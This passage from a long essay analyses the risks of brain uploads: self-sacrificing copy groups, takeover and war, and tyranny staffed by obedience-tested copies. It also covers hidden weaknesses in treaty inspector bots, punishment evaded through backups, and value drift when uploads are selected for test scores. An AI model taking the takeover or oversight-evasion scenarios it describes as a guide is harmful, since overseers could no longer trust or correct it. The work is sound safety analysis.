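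Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Avoiding sleep and leisure would account for much of the gain. An upload that works eight hours a day occupies its computer for all 24, but one-hour copies can work around the clock, so the same machine does three times as much. In the running example, 1,000 brain-equivalents would do the work of 3,000 ordinary staff, but this would require deleting 24,000 copies a day.

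Copying would also change training. An employer could teach thousands or millions of copies of one person by different methods, test them all, delete all but the best and copy the best for the next round. Shulman also considered altering the brain model itself, which the next section covers. An ordinary gang could try 1,000 ways of getting past a replica of a bank's defences, but whoever succeeded would have to teach the others. A gang of uploads could replace the others with copies of the one that succeeded.

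The same method could produce reliably loyal uploads. Testers could stage bribes and threats for a copy and inspect its software as it runs. This would tell them more than testing a human employee, who remembers the test and may behave differently afterwards. The testers could put the upload to work from the file they saved before the test, so it would start in exactly the same state as the copy that passed. They would still learn only how it responds to the temptations they had thought of.

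Different experiences would change the copies, so Shulman supposed that they would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values could drift. Fresh copies of the tested state would replace them. He called such a group a *superorganism*, meaning related uploads who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. The abstract for his seminar that January, Oxford Martin School's *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), compares such groups to social insects.

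The last step depends on Hanson's economics. If wages barely cover the rent of a computer, even a modestly more productive group can outbid everyone else for computers, and uploads that refuse deletion can't afford to run. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them. Shulman concluded that superorganisms would probably dominate unless some global authority could control the competition.

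### Whether copies would stay loyal

Shulman's groups need members who accept what most people would call death. But the philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is *Relation R*, the link between you and a future person who remembers your experiences, carries out your intentions and has your character. In his best-known example, a teletransporter destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. If Relation R is what matters, the traveller has lost nothing important. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman cited, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the traveller dies.

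A copy facing deletion is in a worse position than the traveller, because the person who carries on will be a sibling restarted from an earlier file. Hanson compared this to drinking too much at a party and forgetting the evening. That seems fair for a copy that has existed for an hour, but much less fair for one that has existed for a year and fallen in love, since its sibling will know nothing about that year. So copies will probably accept deletion less readily the longer they live.

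The physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, warned that later discoveries could change people's views about personal identity. Before genetics, a community might reasonably have thought that a child's father was simply the man who raised it. DNA did not prove this wrong, but it added a fact that many people care about. A scientific theory of consciousness might similarly change views about copies. For safety, what the copies believe matters more than whether it is true. If they all accept deletion for the same reason, a discovery that undermines that reason could turn them all against deletion at once.

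Some superorganisms could form without their members accepting Parfit's theory. Shulman observed that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so 100 million times, if other copies could continue her life's projects. The whole group could be copied from one such person, so it hardly matters that most people would refuse.

A copy that accepts deletion may still not be loyal to the other copies, because two people with identical desires can want incompatible things. If a selfish man wants to live in his house, each of his copies wants to live there too, and only one can have it, so the copies may well become rivals. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) therefore limits its claim to minds with *non-indexical* goals, which are goals that don't refer to "me" or "mine". A wish to save a rainforest is one example, since it is the same wish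 in every copy. Copies of a patriot may likewise share a goal and fight for it as an army.

In his earlier paper, Shulman gave a partial answer for egoists. Someone who cares equally about all their future copies would have a reason to train them to care about one another and get along, because a fight between them would hurt people the original cares about.

No one knows how long the copies' loyalty would last. Two copies of a 40-year-old would still share more than 97% of their experience after a year apart, but one conversation can change a person's mind about a crime. People with strong commitments usually keep them for months, so copies of a committed person would probably still agree after a week-long operation. They would be less likely to agree after ten years, since political movements whose founders started with the same convictions have often split sooner.

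Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. He also thought that an upload with a million copies would try hard to be different from them, including in its values. As evidence, he claimed that identical twins who live together differ more than twins who grow up apart, but he cited no study.

An upload's copies might also be loyal to someone else. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in Econlib (2016) that most uploads would in effect be slaves with little human personality, because humans would at first decide which brains to copy and in what conditions. If he is right, the copies will be about as dangerous as the people who give them orders. A human with equal computing power who owned such copies could then be as dangerous as an upload that led copies of itself.

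### War, tyranny and treaties

Shulman illustrated the military danger with two powers that both have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, which ought to deter them. Shulman argued that for the members of a superorganism, such losses would be no worse than the deletions of a normal working day, because the group could replace the lost members on new hardware built with the spoils of war.

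A group of uploads reduced to a tenth of its size needs a little over three doublings to recover. If it could double every three weeks, roughly the pace Hanson expects for an economy of uploads, it would recover in ten weeks. But it could recover quickly only if enough factories and computers survived, and a strike that killed 90% of the copies would probably destroy most of them too.

Hanson had seen "no clear military implications" in uploading beyond the risks of any sudden change. Soldiers with backups need not fear death, but he regarded them as another form of cheap labour, which does not determine whether attack is easier than defence. He may be right, but Shulman's example is about deterrence. A threat to kill people works only on those who mind dying, so an opponent would have to threaten something else, such as the group's stored files or its goals. Bostrom and Shulman later wrote,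 more cautiously, that some superorganisms may have an advantage in war, depending on their motives, provided they can recover and pursue their aims better afterwards.

They also noticed that copying makes conquest more profitable. An invader that massacres a country's people loses their labour, but one that breaks into a digital population's computers can delete the inhabitants, run its own copies on the same machines and keep the whole country's production.

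A ruler could staff the army, the police and the civil service with copies of one loyal person. Shulman suggested that there could be as many copies as other residents, and that fresh copies could replace them all before any began to have doubts. One common way for tyrannies to fail is that their own forces refuse orders. In August 1991, for example, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Copies would be much less likely to refuse if they had existed for only a day and all came from a saved state of that person's mind that had passed tests of obedience.

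Shulman thought the same methods could do much good. Incorruptible police could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Two countries that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors copied from people on both sides, any of whom could raise the alarm independently. The inspectors would be allowed to send only short, public messages, leaving little room for codes, and both sides would regularly return them to a saved state so they could not carry military secrets home.

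Bostrom and Shulman discussed artificial inspectors of this kind, which they called *treaty bots*. They warned that a less skilled country might miss a hidden weakness that its rival had built into one. One remedy is for the less skilled side to design the inspector and the more skilled side to check it, but this fails if the less skilled side can't build a good enough one.

The dangerous uses seem likely to come first, because one determined group can attempt a takeover, while a treaty requires two governments that distrust each other to agree on the software. Shulman advised choosing, testing and educating the earliest uploads carefully, so that any superorganisms that grew from them would have decent values.

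### Hanson's reply and The Age of Em

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He observed that both evolution and human organisations achieve much more shared loyalty on small scales than on large ones. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family do, and the members of a firm share them more closely than the people of a nation. He thought this was because parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, which changes their values, and finding and correcting the differences may take a lot of work. Even people who share values can fail to coordinate.

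He also thought that short-lived copies would lose too much of what they learned. If copies adapt to different jobs, their improvements may be hard to merge into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. A thief's copies would have the same problem. If the thief deletes them every evening, each new copy has to learn from notes what the last one noticed about the bank's guards. Copies kept on the job for months would learn more but might also become less alike.

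Hanson's last objection was that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the benefits Shulman described. Farmers have long had to live on what their land produced, without needing to be devoted to a larger group. Copies could agree on the terms of their lives before they existed, including ending when they could no longer pay their rent. Uploads would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other people's copies, and applying the same rules within a family of copies would take little extra effort. He concluded that copying might make organisations somewhat larger, but Shulman had given no reason to expect one to take over civilisation.

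This seems a good answer to Shulman's prediction about the economy, but it is less reassuring about crime. Thieves can't sue one another for breaking an agreement, so they depend much more than a law firm does on loyalty and fear. Hanson also conceded that workers copied from the same trained upload would find it easier to agree on values, and a group of 1,000 that did so would be large enough to rob a bank.

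In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) described a society of uploads, which he calls *ems*. Most of the wages go to the 1,000 most productive *clans*, each made up of all the copies of one person. *Spurs*, copies that begin at the start of a working day and end or retire by its close, do most of the work. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* adds that some spurs may last only a couple of subjective hours. Hanson estimated that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, close to the threefold gain from avoiding sleep and leisure, but give up the chance to learn from their tasks. He thought ems would see the end of a spur as choosing not to remember part of their lives.

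Hanson expected ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins, but he did not expect a clan to behave like one person. Its members would avoid competing or arguing with one another, and would bond better if they didn't meet directly. Most would put their energy into working and socialising in teams drawn from several clans. This would give each copy friends from other clans, and some reason not to betray them for the sake of its own.

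Even so, he considered favouritism within clans a more serious problem than nepotism is today, and thought em society would need strong rules against it. A bank could adopt such a rule now by treating all copies of one person as a single employee when deciding who may approve a payment.

Hanson hoped that biological humans would live as the retirees of this society, owning property that ems respected because both relied on the same laws and banks. Caplan thought this would not protect them for long. In an exchange reported by Econlib (2016), he noted that ems would live through millennia in one calendar year. He calculated that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance would be about 40% a year. His calculation implies about 100 generations a year and assumes that the risk in each is independent. But a society that had respected property for 50 generations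 might be less likely to stop in the next. Hanson answered that he had never promised humans safety beyond the calendar year or two that he expected the era to last.

### Punishing someone who has a backup

Dennett (2019), in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, returned to the problem of punishment that his story about the brain in Houston had raised. He had asked students at Tufts University to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. The difficulty was giving the robot something to lose. Prison would barely trouble it unless its makers gave it a longing to wander that it could not switch off, and dismantling it would not kill it if its software survived. Dennett thought such robots, like Superman, were too invulnerable to make a credible promise. He also imagined people who kept weekly backups. They could dive off a high bridge on Saturday, be restored from Friday's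 backup on Sunday, and enjoy the video.

His point about prison does not apply to an upload, because it already has the human longing to wander and human boredom and loneliness. But courts would have to decide whether to measure its sentence in subjective or calendar time. The fast upload would serve ten subjective years in less than four days, while ten calendar years would feel to it like 10,000.

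Backups are a bigger problem. They make punishment less frightening, but only to an uploaded mind that thinks of its copy's future as its own, or that cares more about a cause than about itself. Shulman's superorganisms need the same attitude. An uploaded thief who had it could save a copy on Friday, rob a bank on Saturday and, if arrested, let the Friday copy start again while the Saturday one sat in prison. A thief without it would still fear prison, because the one in the cell would suffer as much as anyone else.

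In his 2019 essay, Deutsch replied to Dennett that copying is expensive because a running copy needs hardware and a share of its maker's possessions. He argued that courts could still impose fines, which would reduce a criminal's access to physical resources. He compared someone who hides behind copies to a gangster boss who sends underlings to commit crimes and take the blame, which the law already has ways of dealing with. He added that most people keep their promises for moral reasons and not mainly from fear.

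His last point is probably true of most uploads, as it is of most people, but the law also has to deal with the rest. The cost of copying gives less protection than he suggests, because a stored backup doesn't need a processor until someone starts it.

Fines are the best part of his answer. Suppose a group of copies can steal $1 million and keep it, and the police trace half of such thefts to the group. A fine of more than $2 million would make the theft lose money on average, whether or not the copies mind deletion. This works only if the group has $2 million and wants to keep it, so it wouldn't deter a group that has already spent everything on its cause.

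The gangster comparison works less well. Prosecutors often convict bosses by offering their underlings shorter sentences in return for evidence, and a copy that is indifferent to prison has no reason to accept. But bosses can keep their underlings ignorant, while a copy knows everything its original knew when they separated, so the police could learn a great deal if one copy decided to talk.

Bostrom and Shulman suggested that governments might have to aim penalties at a self-sacrificing group's goals, or at whoever created it. For example, a court could confiscate the funds of a group that steals to build temples. But other people may want temples too, and the government would have to avoid punishing them for that.

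### Debts, votes and benefits

It is also unclear which copies should be held liable for a crime. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson suggested holding every copy liable for what any one of them did, with fines as the usual penalty and insurance to spread the cost. Lenders could similarly refuse credit to every copy if one deliberately defaulted. One reason for shared responsibility, given by Bostrom and Shulman, is that the law already punishes people for what they did decades ago, and two copies that separated last week may resemble each other more than a person resembles their younger self.

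That seems too harsh on a copy that separated before anyone thought of the crime. If the thief had already planned the robbery when saving the Friday backup, the backup took part in the planning, and conspiracy laws would fit fairly well. If the thief thought of it on Saturday morning, the backup has done nothing. Hanson noted that saved copies can show what someone knew and intended, so they could help a court find out which happened. Courts don't have this kind of evidence for a human defendant, because they can't question the person as they were the day before the crime.

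Elections would need new rules as well. If a town's voters favored a new bridge by 1,400 to 600, one more opponent could block it by voting alongside 1,000 copies of themselves. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggested that people who make such "voting-clones" might have to share their own vote with them. They thought this no more unfair than limiting births would be if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Society would surely impose such a limit, perhaps by quota or by making parents deposit enough money to support each baby. Without similar limits on copying, any guaranteed income for every citizen would soon run out of money.

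A shared vote would become less fair over time. After 30 years, 1,000 copies might have different jobs, friends and politics, but each would still have only a thousandth of a vote. Hanson preferred giving votes in proportion to speed, although he admitted that checking everyone's speed would require intrusive monitoring. In the running example, the single fast upload would then have as many votes as all 1,000 copies combined, so nobody could gain votes by switching between the two arrangements, though they could still gain votes by buying more computers.

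Some minds might copy themselves before an election and merge again afterwards. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, announcing a paper in *New in Draft*, calls beings that can divide and merge at will "fission-fusion monsters".

Gaining votes this way is a special danger by the definition used here, because an equipped human can't get extra votes by buying hardware. It may also be the easiest to prevent, since a legislature could set the rules before anyone uploads a person.

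### How 1,000 copies differ from other groups of 1,000

Human groups already do much of what makes copies of a mind worrying. Soldiers die for their comrades, and cults persuade people to give up their families and savings.

| Group of 1,000 | What holds it together | How it adds a member | What happens to a doubter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Pay and contracts | Recruits and trains for weeks or months | Complains, resigns or informs |
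| Army | Discipline and loyalty to comrades | Recruits and trains for months | Obeys, or risks punishment |
| Cult | Belief and pressure from other members | Persuades over months or years | Stays silent, or leaves and loses friends |
| Copies of one upload | Aims they had before copying | Sends a file | Disagrees openly, or disappears at the next reset |

The clearest difference between a group of copies and a company or an army is how fast the group can grow. An upload of one to three petabytes would take six to 17 hours to cross a single 400-gigabit-per-second link, and its operator would then have another fully trained adult. An army may need 20 years to replace its best officer, while a group of copies could replace a lost member by running a saved file on a spare computer.

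Copying also multiplies rare combinations of qualities. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the skill to carry out some terrible plan, one in a million is fanatical enough to want to, and the two qualities are unrelated. Only about eight people in the world would have both. A cult would have to find them, or make do with fanatics who lack the skill and experts who may lose their nerve. If one of the eight is an upload, it could make 1,000 copies of itself, each with both qualities. A human among the eight with the same computing power would need software that was equally skilled and would not refuse to help.

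Copies would also keep secrets better than ordinary conspirators. If each of 1,000 ordinary conspirators has a 0.1% chance of going to the police in a given year, and they decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will go. Copies of the same mind would tend to make the same decision, so if the original would never have informed on the group, the copies probably won't either, at least while they are new. Daily resets would prevent doubts that take months to develop.

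The similarity that makes copies loyal also gives them the same weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker could experiment on one copy until something worked, then use it on the whole clan. A fraud that deceives one copy will probably deceive the rest, while in a company of 1,000 different people somebody might see through it. The police could benefit too, because an argument that persuades one captured copy to confess has a good chance of working on the others, unless they have lived apart long enough to become different people.

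## Editing a mind and copying it imperfectly

Knowing the original person is a good reason to trust an upload only if the scan was accurate and nobody has edited the upload's mind since.

### Changes that only software allows

Drugs, surgery and training already alter people's minds, but not very precisely. A drug spreads through the whole brain and the rest of the body. A surgeon can aim at one spot but cannot put back what they remove. Training is safer but can take years. An engineer working on an upload could strengthen one kind of connection by 3% in one region, observe the effects for a week, and then restore the unedited mind exactly from a saved file.

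The engineer would also learn more from each attempt. A drug trial compares different people, so researchers may need hundreds of volunteers to detect a small effect. With uploads, the engineer could start 1,000 copies from the same state, alter half and give every copy the same task.

Sotala suggests that uploads could begin by imitating the effects of known drugs and surgery, and might later design new mental abilities. One of his examples, from Yudkowsky, is a *codic cortex* that would perceive the structure of code as directly as the visual cortex perceives objects. A thief with one might see the weak point in a bank's software at a glance. An equipped human with a good enough program would get a list of weak points instead, which is probably just as useful.

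Better algorithms complicate the idea of equal computing power because they can get more out of the same hardware. Sotala also cites a production-planning problem on which performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. If engineers found a way to run the same mind with a tenth of the computation, a budget of 1,000 brain-equivalents would run 10,000 copies. Better algorithms could also improve the equipped human's programs, but not the human's brain.

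Edits to motives are more worrying than edits to skills. Sotala warns of *wireheading*, in which a mind alters itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. An upload grieving for its friends might give itself the delusion that they were still alive, and then see no reason to undo the change. This would be more sad than dangerous. An uploaded thief who switched off guilt during a robbery would be a greater threat, especially if the thief, now without guilt, decided to leave it off.

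### Breeding a cleverer upload

An upload might raise its own intelligence by imitating evolution, without understanding how its brain works. It would make many copies of itself, change each one at random, test them all, keep the best and repeat. The employers in Shulman's scenario would use copies in a similar way to find good training methods, but here the search would alter the brain itself. If the best copy from each round were better at planning the next one, progress might speed up.

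However, some changes that raise a copy's score on an ability test will also alter what it cares about. The test doesn't measure that, and someone who doesn't understand the brain cannot tell which changes have this effect.

Some invented numbers show how this could add up. Suppose that random changes lower a copy's test score by two points on average, with a standard deviation of one point. They also shift its concern for other people by an average of zero points, with the same standard deviation. In each round the upload alters 1,000 copies and keeps the top scorer. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve typically lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the winner gains about 3.24 − 2 = 1.24 points.

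| Rounds | Copies made worse at the test | Gain in score | Typical change in concern, if unrelated to score | Average change in concern, if slightly opposed to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 977 | 1.2 | 1 point either way | −0.3 |
| 10 | 9,770 | 12 | 3 points either way | −3 |
| 100 | 97,700 | 124 | 10 points either way | −32 |

The last column assumes a correlation of only −0.1 between the effects on score and on concern. In the first round, the correlation's effect is small compared with that of chance. But over many rounds, chance changes partly cancel out, while the correlation's effect builds up in the same direction. The calculation also assumes that useful changes never become harder to find, which favors the search.

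The damaged copies are a reason to expect that the first people to run the search will be incautious. A hundred rounds would produce nearly 98,000 damaged copies, some presumably confused or in distress, and many considerate people would refuse to start. Early scans will also destroy the brain and may often fail, so the first volunteers may be unusually willing to take risks. The people most likely to run the search would then be among the least likely to worry about how it affects their values. Many of today's uploading enthusiasts also worry about AI safety, which partly offsets this, but I expect that effect to weaken as uploading becomes more common.

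A careful upload could keep an unaltered copy of itself and have it question each winner before the next round, since few people could better judge whether the winner had changed. The upload could also stop the rounds once it was clever enough to study its own brain and make changes it understood. These precautions take time, and a rival who skipped them would pull ahead, so they would work best if one responsible organisation controlled the technology or governments enforced common rules.

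Testing takes time too. If each test lasted a week, 100 rounds would take almost two years on 1,000 brain-equivalents. If testers watched each round's winner for a year in case it slowly went mad, the 100 rounds would take a century.

A human with equal computing power could run the same kind of search on AI programs, and those programs might also acquire bad aims. But the human's own values would not change, so the human could still object to those aims. Humans who enhanced their own brains would lose this advantage. A reader commenting on *overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* pointed out that it isn't obvious how to raise a mind's intelligence while keeping its preferences, whether the mind is a machine or a person.

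### Why most changes would do harm

Hanson doubted that uploads could improve themselves much by random search, because brains are fragile and nobody understands them well enough to choose better changes. The parts of the brain evolved to work together. People with Williams syndrome, for example, lack about 26 genes. They usually have learning difficulties but talk fluently, and as children they approach strangers without the normal wariness. Even if one change to a brain succeeds, a second may fail because the first has left the brain less able to tolerate change.

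Evolution gives another reason for doubt. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest asking of any proposed enhancement why natural selection has not already made it. If a slightly higher level of some brain chemical improved memory without drawbacks, people would probably have evolved that level already. But some of the drawbacks that limited evolution would not affect an upload. A bigger brain needs more food, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, while an upload with extra neurons would need only more hardware.

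Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, noted that much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development, which makes adults hard to enhance. An uploaded adult would have the same problem. Engineers could perhaps grow an improved brain in software from infancy, but that would produce a new person.

On the other hand, brains can survive drastic changes. Surgeons have removed or disconnected half the brain in children with severe epilepsy, many of whom grow up able to walk and talk. This tolerance gives a search through altered copies better odds, since more of them would function, but a brain that tolerates damage may still be hard to improve.

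The sceptics seem right about uploads that nobody understands. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes (2023), who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, imagines an upload that is an unreadable file. It runs perfectly, but random changes mostly break it. He would consider this excellent for safety. If people could instead read the upload's program and its parts were labelled, experimenters could give it ten times as many neurons in its cortex, or replace all its natural drives with a drive to raise a company's share price.

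Byrnes thinks only the readable kind of emulation is feasible, because engineers could not get one to work without understanding the brain. If he is right, brains will stop being hard to edit at about the time uploads become possible.

### What a scan could miss

Byrnes's reasons for thinking that emulation requires understanding are also reasons to expect mistakes. A wiring diagram leaves out a lot of what neurons do. When a baby suckles, for instance, certain neurons in its mother's brain fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes milk flow. Neither synapses nor electrical junctions link these neurons. Researchers took decades to develop a model that reproduced the pulses, in which the neurons coordinate by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

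Some learning rules are also very slow. People who feel sick a few hours after eating something new often come to dislike it. Byrnes cites a 2015 study by Adaikkan and Rosenblum that may explain how. Within half an hour, a new taste sets off two chemical processes in certain neurons, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight. Engineers who measured such neurons for a few seconds at a time would miss these processes. If other learning depends on similarly slow processes, an upload that lacks them could do well in an afternoon's tests and still be poor at learning from the delayed results of its actions.

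Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, counts around ten common chemical messengers in the brain and some 200 less common chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. Some of them drift between cells instead of crossing a synapse. Eth doubts that scans of dead tissue, even combined with laboratory experiments on living neurons, can show how these chemicals work. He thinks emulation will need microscopic probes inside living brains.

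An overactive thyroid gland can make a person anxious and irritable, so even an upload with a perfectly copied brain might have a different temperament from the original person if engineers set its simulated hormone levels incorrectly.

Copying errors may affect motives more than ability. Byrnes regards the cortex as a fairly uniform learning system, but thinks innate drives depend on many small, specialised groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem. If he is right, engineers could get the cortex right by studying plentiful samples, but would have to investigate each of the deeper groups separately. Marblestone and Payne note in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that the most detailed maps of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. An upload built mainly from knowledge of the cortex might therefore reason well but have strange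 motives.

Engineers might try to fill such gaps with machine learning. One of Byrnes's readers proposed recording a mouse with cameras and sensors, then training an artificial network until it behaved like the mouse. A second program would learn to predict such networks from brain scans. This would avoid much of the difficult neuroscience, but the result might be only a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary.

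### Minds that seem normal

Neurologists have seen people keep their intelligence while their character changes. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant, known as EVR, whose surgeons had removed a brain tumour along with part of his frontal lobes. His intelligence scores stayed well above average, but he went into business with a man of doubtful reputation, lost his savings and went through two divorces. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later gave him tests of social and moral reasoning, and he did at least as well as healthy people. EVR could explain what a sensible person would do but often failed to do it himself, so an upload with the same fault might easily pass an interview.

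EVR mainly harmed himself. Jordan Grafman and colleagues (1996) looked for aggression in 279 Vietnam veterans with head wounds and 57 uninjured veterans. Those with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes were more aggressive than the rest, although they usually confronted people verbally rather than assaulting them.

Fear can change too. A woman known as SM has a rare disease that destroyed her amygdalae, two small structures deep in the brain. When researchers had her handle snakes and visit a haunted house, she showed curiosity but no fear. Yet she panicked when she breathed air containing a lot of carbon dioxide, so some fear must start outside the amygdalae and depend on signals from the body. An upload without simulated lungs might lose that fear as well. SM is not violent, and criminals have threatened her more than once. But an upload that wanted to commit a crime would be harder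 to deter if it had no fear of prison.

Drugs for Parkinson's disease show that a chemical change can be enough to change a person's behaviour. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) studied 3,090 patients, some of whom took *dopamine agonists*, drugs that imitate the brain chemical dopamine. About 17% of those patients had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour, compared with 7% of the others. The survey alone can't prove that the drugs were responsible, but these compulsions often fade when doctors reduce the dose. Patients sometimes hide the compulsions from their families for a long time. An emulation that slightly exaggerated the effects of dopamine might develop similar compulsions and hide them too.

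Eth is more optimistic about faulty uploads. He argues that brains tolerate small errors, and that psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people. This is an advantage over an unfamiliar kind of AI. However, EVR's case suggests that intelligence can survive an injury that badly damages judgement, and that the usual tests may not detect the damage. Testers would do better to give the upload money, colleagues and several months of ordinary life, then compare its behaviour with the original person's.

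### Random differences between a person and a copy

Shores (2011) argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that even a perfect replica would diverge from its original. Neurons fire somewhat irregularly, and he thinks the irregularity resembles that of a stock market, where extreme events are surprisingly common and each one affects what happens later. He compares a brain to a slot machine. If a copy of the machine always gave the same results as the original, people could use it to predict the original, which would no longer be a game of chance. If the copy gives its own random results, the two machines soon have different histories. Shores concludes that trying to copy a person may produce somebody else.

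This argument seems to be a weak reason for fear. A copy needs to reproduce only the general pattern of randomness in a brain, not the same random events. If the random events in your own brain had gone differently this morning, you might have ordered tea instead of coffee, but you would have had the same character.

The wrong pattern may cause problems, though. Shores cites research by Alex Pouget and colleagues suggesting that variation in neurons' responses helps the brain judge how uncertain it is, so an upload with too little randomness might be overconfident. Shores also doubts that digital noise can replace the continuous variation of living tissue, but he does not show that people's characters depend on the difference.

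### Dangerous discoveries along the way

The research needed to create an upload poses a separate danger. Before scientists can reproduce a whole brain, they will probably be able to reproduce useful parts of one, such as the rules by which the cortex learns. An AI company could run those rules on a much larger network and use ordinary machine learning to supply whatever was missing. The program would have to work, but it wouldn't have to resemble a particular person. It might have much of a brain's power without a human conscience, and it could arrive years before the first upload.

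On this view, research into emulation does harm until it almost completely succeeds. Shulman similarly worries that understanding *cortical columns*, small groups of neurons that recur throughout the cortex, might let people build brain-inspired AI before they could emulate a specific human mind.

One objection is that AI is already advancing quickly with little help from neuroscience, so a few borrowed ideas may make no difference. That is plausible, but it also weakens the case for uploads, because an upload may not be much use if a brain contains nothing that AI developers still want. Secrecy is unlikely to solve the problem, since a project this large would need many specialists to keep quiet for years.

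Byrnes agrees that projects to emulate a complete brain are probably harmful, but he makes an exception for mapping the brain's wiring. He thinks that wiring mainly records what a brain has learned, and that a map would add little to existing knowledge of how the cortex learns. He thinks it would help much more with the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he hopes to discover how compassion works and perhaps how to give it to an AI. His essay on reverse engineering adds that both routes to uploading begin with such a map. Still, he expects any period with uploads but no other brain-like AI to last a couple of years at most.

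His exception seems reasonable for wiring alone. But researchers who have a map will want to make it run, and they may be more interested in intelligence than in compassion.

Eth compares uploads with AI written from scratch and AI based loosely on the brain. He ranks uploads as the safest and, like Bostrom, loosely brain-like AI as the most dangerous. An AI written from scratch may at least have an orderly design. Uploads and loosely brain-like AI are both messy, but only uploads have human compassion. As AI becomes more like a human brain, safety first falls and then rises, roughly in a J-shaped curve.

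Bostrom seems to prefer AI written from scratch to uploads. He argues that such AI will eventually be more powerful than uploads, so starting with uploads means facing two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth replies that uploads would make the second transition safer. They could think faster than biological people, and society could choose clever and decent people to upload. They could provide far more human feedback for an AI to learn from. Eth expects uploads to improve themselves more slowly than an AI could, which would give others time to intervene. But he concedes that a competitive economy might select profitable uploads rather than ethical ones.

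Eth wanted uploads to come first, but that now seems unlikely. In any case, dangerous discoveries made on the way to uploading are not a danger specific to uploads, because a human with equal computing power could run brain-like AI too.

### When an upload is no longer a fair comparison

Eth's curve suggests that a mind halfway between a person and a machine could be worse than either. A badly edited upload might be such a mind, even though it began as a copy of a human brain.

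According to Shores, Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap counts an individual emulation as successful if its activity is more like the original brain's than any other brain's. This standard is too low for safety. After his operation, EVR's brain presumably still resembled his old brain more than anyone else's, so it would have met this standard. The roadmap's highest level requires the original person to continue to exist as the emulation, but philosophers may never agree on when that happens.

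A more practical test is to ask the original's friends and colleagues to predict how the upload will behave when honesty would hurt its interests. If they predict this about as well as they could for the original after similar experiences, we can fairly treat the upload as a human with more computing power. If they do much worse, their knowledge of the original is no longer a good reason to trust the upload.

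An edit with the effect of a strong coffee would pass easily, and an equipped human can get the same effect by drinking one. A codic cortex might also pass if the upload's character stayed the same. A version of the upload selected after 100 rounds of random search probably would not pass. A badly scanned upload could fail before anyone edited it.

Ordinary people can also fail this test. A brain injury or a new drcan make someone's behaviour unpredictable even to their family, but they remain human. An upload that has changed only that much is still within the human range, although an employer that trusts it with money would be wise to review its access. Unlike a person, an upload could make such a change deliberately over a weekend and return to work on Monday with the same memories and manner. Its employer would need to know about the edit and get new references from people who had met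 the edited version.

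## Human motives with more than human power

Suppose the scan was perfect and nobody has edited the upload. It then wants what the original person wanted, and old friends can predict what it will do in ordinary situations. Its safety depends on how that person would behave with far more power than anyone normally has.

### The case for trusting a copied human

Mineault and colleagues recount three reasons Bostrom gave for thinking that brain emulation is a safer route to human-level AI than the alternatives. First, people have long experience predicting one another and could use it to predict an upload, though the upload could also use it to predict them. Second, an upload would inherit human values. Third, emulation needs so much scanning equipment that society should have advance warning, whereas a single clever idea could make other kinds of AI arrive years earlier.

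Mineault and colleagues find a weakness in each reason. People may be unable to follow the reasoning of a mind that runs much faster than theirs. Human motives include aggression and a desire for power. Rough early emulations might speed up work on later ones, leaving less warning. But Mineault and colleagues add that emulations need only be safer than the alternatives. They also mention a workshop that rated emulation as potentially the most useful contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

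These are reasons to prefer an upload to an unfamiliar AI. They are much weaker reasons to prefer an upload to a human with equal computing power, who also has human motives and whose neighbours have known them just as long. At best, inherited motives make the upload as trustworthy as that human.

A more ambitious argument is that if you had to hand great power to some other mind, your own upload might be the only one you had good reason to trust. AI developers have to work out what someone wants and then build a machine that pursues it, and they could fail at either step. Uploading skips both steps, since your upload would already love your family and share your opinions, and it would probably feel some protectiveness towards you. The argument seems plausible for many people, though less so for those who mainly want things for themselves. But your upload would care about your neighbours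 only as much as you already did.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that an emulated brain may behave less morally than the original because its surroundings and abilities will be so different. A cashier who has never stolen may be honest, or may never have had a chance to steal without getting caught.

### Sharing desires without sharing interests

A person can have human desires without caring about other people's. Two hungry people who want the same loaf have identical desires, and they may fight over it. People rarely give another person's interests the same weight as their own except in love, and even devoted parents keep some wishes for themselves. Most people have a conscience, but every large society has also needed locks, police and courts.

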